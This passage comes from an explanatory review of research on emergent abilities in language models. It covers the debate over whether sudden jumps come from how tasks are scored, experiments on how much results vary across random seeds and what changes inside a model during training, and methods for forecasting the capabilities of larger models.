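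They gave transformers credit for classifying handwritten characters only when the model classified every image in a sequence correctly, and got similar curves. A third type of network, trained on handwritten digits, behaved the same way. These experiments show that a metric alone can produce a convincing emergence graph, but not that it did so for any particular language task, since a real threshold could produce the same graph.

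### Whether smooth also means predictable

In Quanta Magazine's second article, in February 2024, Koyejo defended the broader conclusion, saying the transition is "much more predictable than people give it credit for." Tianshi Li replied that the Stanford paper doesn't explain how to predict which metrics will show abrupt improvement, or when, "so in that sense, these abilities are still unpredictable."

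Li's objection is strong, because drawing a smooth curve through existing results is different from forecasting the next one. In the simple model, a developer who knew $p$ for a future model could work out its exact-match score. But to know $p$, the developer would have to extrapolate the loss on that specific task, and the scaling laws cover only the average loss. Wei had agreed in 2023 that a smooth substitute metric would be very valuable if it could predict a jump in the metric people care about, but said he had seen no substantial evidence that one could. Windows on Theory adds that nobody may know how to break a complex task into simpler, predictable parts before a model has solved it.

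The Stanford researchers' own later work supports Li on multiple-choice tests. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) followed individual questions through five model families and twelve benchmarks. They first measured the logarithm of the probability that a model gave to the correct answer among everything it could have written. On ARC Challenge, a science test, this quantity had a correlation above 0.75 with training computation for about 90% of questions. When they compared the correct answer's probability with those of the listed options only, the share of questions with a correlation that high fell to about 40%.

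Accuracy on multiple-choice questions is hard to predict because it depends on how the model spreads probability over the wrong options. Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.4 on a four-option question. It answers correctly if it splits the other 0.6 equally, giving each wrong option 0.2, but incorrectly if it puts the whole 0.6 on one of them. A forecast therefore has to cover the wrong options for each question too, and the errors don't cancel out in the average. Switching from accuracy to the Brier score didn't restore the lost predictability, so a continuous metric can remove the appearance of a jump and still leave the result hard to forecast.

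### Jumps that survive a change of metric

Alex Tamkin praised the Stanford paper in the same Quanta article for separating the parts of multi-step tasks, but said "we can't say that all of these jumps are a mirage." He argued that some jumps remain even with continuous metrics or single-step tasks. Wei's example is converting phonetic symbols into ordinary spelling, one of the six LaMDA tasks. The cross-entropy loss on this task has a large kink where it departs from its earlier trend. This is better evidence than a jump in BLEU because cross-entropy has no cut-off and doesn't require an exact match, though the evidence comes from a single model family.

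Wei also pointed to tasks on which scores fall over several model sizes and then rise sharply. The $p^L$ model can't explain these, because a steady rise in $p$ can't lower $p^L$. On a multiple-choice test, however, a wrong option could gain probability faster than the correct one for a while, so the fall doesn't by itself rule out smooth changes in the probabilities.

Du and colleagues ran a more direct test. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and evaluated them repeatedly during training. On the exam benchmark MMLU and a Chinese equivalent, C-Eval, they measured accuracy, the probability of the correct option and the Brier score. By all three measures, the models did no better than guessing until their training loss fell to about 2.2, and then improved gradually. This supports a threshold at which learning becomes visible under any of the three metrics, but not a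 sudden jump from failure to mastery.

Schaeffer and colleagues became more cautious about their claim during 2023. In the April preprint, they wrote that metric choice was "likely wholly responsible" for emergent abilities. In May, Schaeffer told Stanford HAI that if artificial general intelligence emerges, "we should be able to see it coming", a claim that goes well beyond tests of arithmetic and multiple choice. In the conference version, published later that year, they said only that metrics were possibly responsible for some claimed cases. Both versions state that the work doesn't rule out emergent abilities in language models, and the later one adds that some might genuinely appear abruptly while others are due to the metric.

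*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, also concludes that metric choice explains some reported jumps but not all. Its counterexamples include sharp changes in continuous metrics and in models' internal representations during single training runs, where the metric stays fixed and researchers can watch the change as it happens.

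## Controlled training runs and attempts at prediction

Most points on the 2022 benchmark curves represent a single trained model, so chance may explain why a large model succeeded where a smaller one failed. The randomness comes from the model's starting parameters and the order of its training text, which researchers control with a number called the random seed. To separate the effect of chance from that of scale, they can train many copies of each size, changing only the seed, and examine the spread of scores. This is too expensive for a model as large as GPT-3, so the studies below use small or partly retrained models and simple tasks.

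### Two hundred copies of each size

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. The models wrote each sum from its last digit to its first, which makes carrying easier. The researchers trained 200 copies of each model size.

At many sizes, the scores fell into two groups: some copies handled the longer sums well, and others mostly failed. The share of copies with more than 20% accuracy rose gradually with size, except for a sharp rise between two and three layers, but the most common score jumped from low to high.

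An invented example shows how a gradual change can produce a jump. Suppose every failed run scores 5%, every successful run scores 90%, and a share $p$ of runs succeed. Then

$$\text{average score} = 90p + 5(1-p)$$

| Model size | Share of runs that succeed | Average score | Most common score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (smallest) | 10% | 14% | 5% |
| 2 | 25% | 26% | 5% |
| 3 | 40% | 39% | 5% |
| 4 | 60% | 56% | 90% |
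| 5 (largest) | 80% | 73% | 90% |

A developer who trains one model of each size will see only scores of 5 or 90, so any rise on the graph will be a jump, and where it appears will depend partly on luck. The graph can also drop, because there is a 15% chance that the second model succeeds and the third fails.

In practice, successful runs also improve with model size, which is why some curves look smooth. On a second task, counting from one number to another, Zhao and colleagues used 250 seeds and picked out the most extreme curves. With the same data and settings, one seed gave a sudden jump and another a nearly straight line. Chance can produce either shape, but these two curves don't show what it usually produces. The same seed gives unrelated starting parameters at different model sizes, so each curve combines one randomly chosen run per size.

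As the researchers widened the models, average accuracy on the counting task also fell and then recovered, a pattern that Wei had cited against the metric explanation. The average fell because runs became less likely to succeed, even though the successful runs kept getting better.

### Why the result troubles both camps

If jumps came only from strict grading, the two groups should merge under a continuous metric. Zhao and colleagues re-scored the addition models by the loss on the worst token in each answer, which has no cut-off, and the groups remained separate. This measure is severe, closer to exact match than a count of wrong digits would be. They chose it because errors are rare, and averaging over the answer would hide them.

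Some copies could already do the task at sizes where most failed, which is also evidence against the view that an ability becomes available at the size where a benchmark curve turns upward. The tasks still seem to require a minimum capacity, but it lies well below the size at which a typical run succeeds. Successful addition runs appeared suddenly at three layers, or at two attention heads per layer when the researchers varied width instead. On the counting task, one-layer models were nearly perfect at the lengths they had trained on but failed on longer sequences, however wide they were.

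For a test closer to a real language model, the researchers then took Qwen2.5-0.5B, a trained model with half a billion parameters, and replaced the weights in its last attention layer and output layer with random numbers. They made 80 such copies for each of several mixtures of news text and questions from the exam benchmark MMLU, and retrained each copy on its mixture. With 5% exam data, most copies scored near zero. With 10%, the copies split into a group near zero and a group at 25% or more. With over 20%, they all scored around 25% or higher. Copies of a model three times the size did the same with only 10% exam data.

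The split at 10% persisted when the researchers measured loss, and a statistical test rejected the hypothesis that the distribution had a single peak. But random guessing scores 25% on MMLU, so the groups differ mainly in whether a model gives a valid answer. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how models learn the exam's format than about how they learn its subjects. The copies also share most of their starting parameters, so the spread in their results is a poor guide to how much independently trained models would differ.

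The distribution of loss on the training text across the 80 copies, by contrast, had a single smooth peak. Models can therefore be about equally good at predicting text even when only some of them can answer multiple-choice questions. This makes it harder to infer a model's abilities from its overall loss.

### What changes inside a model

One proposed mechanism for sudden learning involves attention, the part of a transformer that sets how much information each position in a text takes from each earlier position. A model has many attention heads, each with its own pattern of weights. Baherwani and colleagues, in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied these patterns in Pythia, a public family of models with checkpoints saved throughout training. They used models of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with each size trained using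 ten random seeds.

One task was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. All ten copies with 160 million parameters learned it, as did all ten with 410 million, but some smaller copies never did. The point at which a model learned the task varied widely between seeds, but larger models learned it earlier on average.

Within a run, the probability of the correct next token stayed very low and then rose sharply from one checkpoint to the next. A run has 143,000 steps, and most checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart. Probability has no pass/fail cut-off, but a graph of it hides early gains that the cross-entropy loss would show. The attention heads provide more convincing evidence.

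At the same point in training, some heads changed from spreading their attention roughly evenly to focusing on particular tokens. One attended to the previous token, and another to the place in the earlier sequence that the model needed to copy. To test whether these patterns caused the improvement, the researchers used patching. They ran the prompt through the first checkpoint that succeeded and recorded every head's attention pattern. Then they ran the same prompt through the preceding checkpoint, which had failed, and forced one head at a time to use its recorded pattern. This identified the heads that most raised the probability of the correct answer.

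Forcing the patterns of up to 16 such heads at once recovered most of the later checkpoint's performance without changing the earlier one's parameters. Some improvement was expected, since the researchers had picked the heads for their effect, but its size suggests that the earlier checkpoint lacked little besides the right attention patterns. Patching more heads improved performance further, so no single head accounted for the ability. Baherwani and colleagues found similar results on three other simple text tasks, including identifying an indirect object, as in completing "Anna and Tom met, and Tom gave the book to" with "Anna".

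They used an artificial task to study why such patterns might appear suddenly. The model sees 16 random bits and must produce 16 more, each indicating whether the number of ones among three particular input bits is odd. A model that attends to only two of the right positions predicts no better than one that attends to none, because the third bit can still make the total odd or even. There are 560 ways to choose three positions from 16.

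The training loss on this task stayed flat for long periods and fell in steps, as the model learned one output bit after another. When the researchers biased the attention towards the correct positions, the model learned smoothly and almost at once. Some of the difficulty seems to come from transformers rather than the task, since MLP-Mixer, a design without attention, was about ten times better at learning the correct pattern.

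These findings partly support Pavlick's first explanation, that a model has learned something new. The focused attention patterns are a different way of processing the text, and the earlier checkpoint didn't have them. But she was describing something only larger models have, and here small models often learned the same patterns, though later and less reliably.

Another experiment by Zhao and colleagues is relevant to her second explanation, that large models learn better heuristics. They trained small models to turn statements into questions. The training examples fit both the grammatical rule and a shortcut, moving the first auxiliary verb to the front. The shortcut turns "The dog that can't swim can run" into "Can't the dog that swim can run?" On test sentences like this one, a model scores 100% if it follows the rule and zero if it uses the shortcut.

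Models with three layers scored around 70%, so they applied neither method consistently. With six layers, most copies scored 100% and some scored zero, so models of the same size trained on the same data could learn either the rule or the shortcut. The question "Have larger models learned something new, or just a heuristic?" may therefore have no single answer, even for one size of model. These results don't show how PaLM named a film from emojis.

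### Forecasts within a training run

An internal change that comes before an ability might serve as a warning. *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026) reports such a change in models of six sizes, with three seeds each, as measured by RankMe. RankMe estimates how many independent directions a model's internal representations use. It changed before the model learned the task in all 54 combinations of hard task, size and seed, though the time of learning typically varied by 300 to 3,600 steps between seeds. The change would still be a poor warning if it also appeared when the ability never followed.

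Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, tested for such false alarms. The ability was induction, which means continuing a sequence by copying what followed it earlier in the text. Induction depends on a head that attends to the previous token, and this head forms first. In 30 two-layer models trained on an artificial language, induction followed the alarm by a median of 975 steps, about 15% of training. Howe then tested the forecasting rule on two new set-ups without changing it. Induction appeared within the predicted 300-step window in 19 of 20 runs. A rule based on the training loss ranked the original runs equally well, but predicted induction only about 50 steps ahead.

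Howe next designed a language in which attending to the previous token was useful in itself, and trained ten models on it that could not learn induction. The alarm went off for all ten, but these false alarms disappeared when it also required an early sign in the model's behaviour. The demonstration is careful, but it covers only one ability, which has a known precursor. Howe acknowledges that most abilities of concern have no known precursor.

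### Forecasts for larger models

Developers and safety researchers would also like to know what a larger model will do before anyone trains it. An early attempt at the hard case, where existing models do no better than guessing, came from Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*. They found that fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of one task, lets weaker models start to succeed at it. The more examples a model gets, the weaker it can be. They described a model's score as

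$$\text{score} = A\,\max(E - L,\, 0) + B$$

Here $L$ is the model's loss on ordinary text, $B$ is the score from guessing, and $E$ is the loss at which scores begin to rise. They modeled $E$ as $k(\log D)^{\alpha} + C$, where $D$ is the number of fine-tuning examples. They fitted this formula to fine-tuned small models, then set $D$ to the few examples in an ordinary prompt to predict when models will begin to succeed without fine-tuning.

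Snell and colleagues fitted the formula to checkpoints of the 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model and checked it against the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions. On all four tasks, the forecast was within 0.1 nats (the unit of loss) of the true point. They then discarded later checkpoints to see how early a forecast could succeed. On MMLU, it worked using checkpoints trained with up to 4.3 times less computation than the ability required. The factor was 3.9 for GSM8K (a set of school maths problems), but only 2.3 for CoLA (a grammar test) and 1.9 for CommonsenseQA. They contrast this with OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4, which spanned a factor of 1,000 in computation but concerned an ability that smaller models already had.

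An error of 0.1 nats can also correspond to a large difference in model size. In a separate forecast, the researchers estimated that LLaMA 2 models would begin to solve APPS, a set of hard programming problems, at a loss 0.15 nats below that of the largest version, which had 70 billion parameters. They estimated that reaching this loss would take about 325 billion parameters, more than four times as many, with a range from 250 to 500 billion. Nobody could check the forecast because no LLaMA 2 model was that large.

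Other researchers have tried to forecast scores directly. *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024) proposed a law for the average score over many tasks and left individual tasks to future work. Lourie and colleagues, who re-examined that study's 46 tasks, also found that the text used to measure loss can change which training corpus looks better. On CoQA, a test of conversational questions, one corpus looked better when they measured loss on web pages, and another when they measured it on computer code.

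Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, were more optimistic. Their team at Apple ran 130 training experiments, with models of up to 17 billion parameters, and fitted the formula

$$-\log Q = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}$$

where $C$ is training computation and $Q$ is accuracy, rescaled on multiple-choice tests so that guessing counts as zero. They forecast scores on twelve benchmarks for models with up to 6.7 times more computation than those in the fit. The average error was 2 percentage points, ranging from 0.5 on the science test SciQ to 5.6 on GSM8K. But for the fit they used only runs at least 5 points above guessing, because lower scores were too noisy. Their forecasts therefore begin once an ability is already visible, which avoids the problem that Snell and colleagues were trying to solve.

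*Small-Scale Experiments*, from October 2026, tests a more basic kind of prediction, using very small models to forecast the loss of larger ones. This worked over a modest range. A law fitted to models with 4 to 34 million parameters gave accurate forecasts for one with 268 million, but only after the researchers had tried 256 training configurations at each size. With 16, they could not reliably fit a law. When extrapolated further, laws fitted to different samples of runs gave very different forecasts.

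The paper doesn't forecast task scores. It assumes that models with equal loss have equal abilities if trained on the same data, and concludes that small experiments are of limited use for predicting large-scale outcomes when the data changes. The retrained Qwen copies suggest that loss alone is an unreliable guide even when the data is the same. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) also cites earlier work in which models with nearly identical loss differed substantially on tasks.

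The longest successful forecast from models that score near zero is from November 2026. van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, made benchmarks easier by degrees, for example by showing a model a worked solution with some of the words masked. Small models that all fail the original test then get different scores, and the differences can be extrapolated. In its simplest form, their law is

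$$\text{score} = \sigma(\beta_1 C + \beta_2 H + \beta_3)$$

where $\sigma$ is an S-shaped function from 0 to 1, $C$ is the logarithm of training computation, and $H$ is the amount of help. More help raises the score much as more computation would. Setting $H$ to zero gives a forecast for the original test.

They tried this on Delphi, a series of models trained with one recipe, whose scores on GSM8K stay near zero until training reaches $10^{22}$ arithmetic operations. For their best forecast, they let a stronger model that had seen the solution influence each word of the answer. From models trained with at most $10^{20}$ operations, they predicted the score of a model trained with $10^{23}$ to within 3 percentage points of its actual 25.9%. An ordinary curve fitted to the same small models' scores gave a prediction 13 points too low. Across all the model families and benchmarks they tested,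 including competition maths and a very hard general exam, the median error was 4.3 points, compared with 21 for ordinary curves.

This is a large advance on a factor of four, though the target models already existed and Delphi was the only series built for such comparisons. The forecasts depended on averaging over seeds. The mean error on Delphi was 3.3 points with three copies at each of the smaller sizes, but 10.2 points with mostly one copy per size. The method also needs a correct worked solution to every problem, so researchers can't use it to predict an ability that nobody has thought to test.
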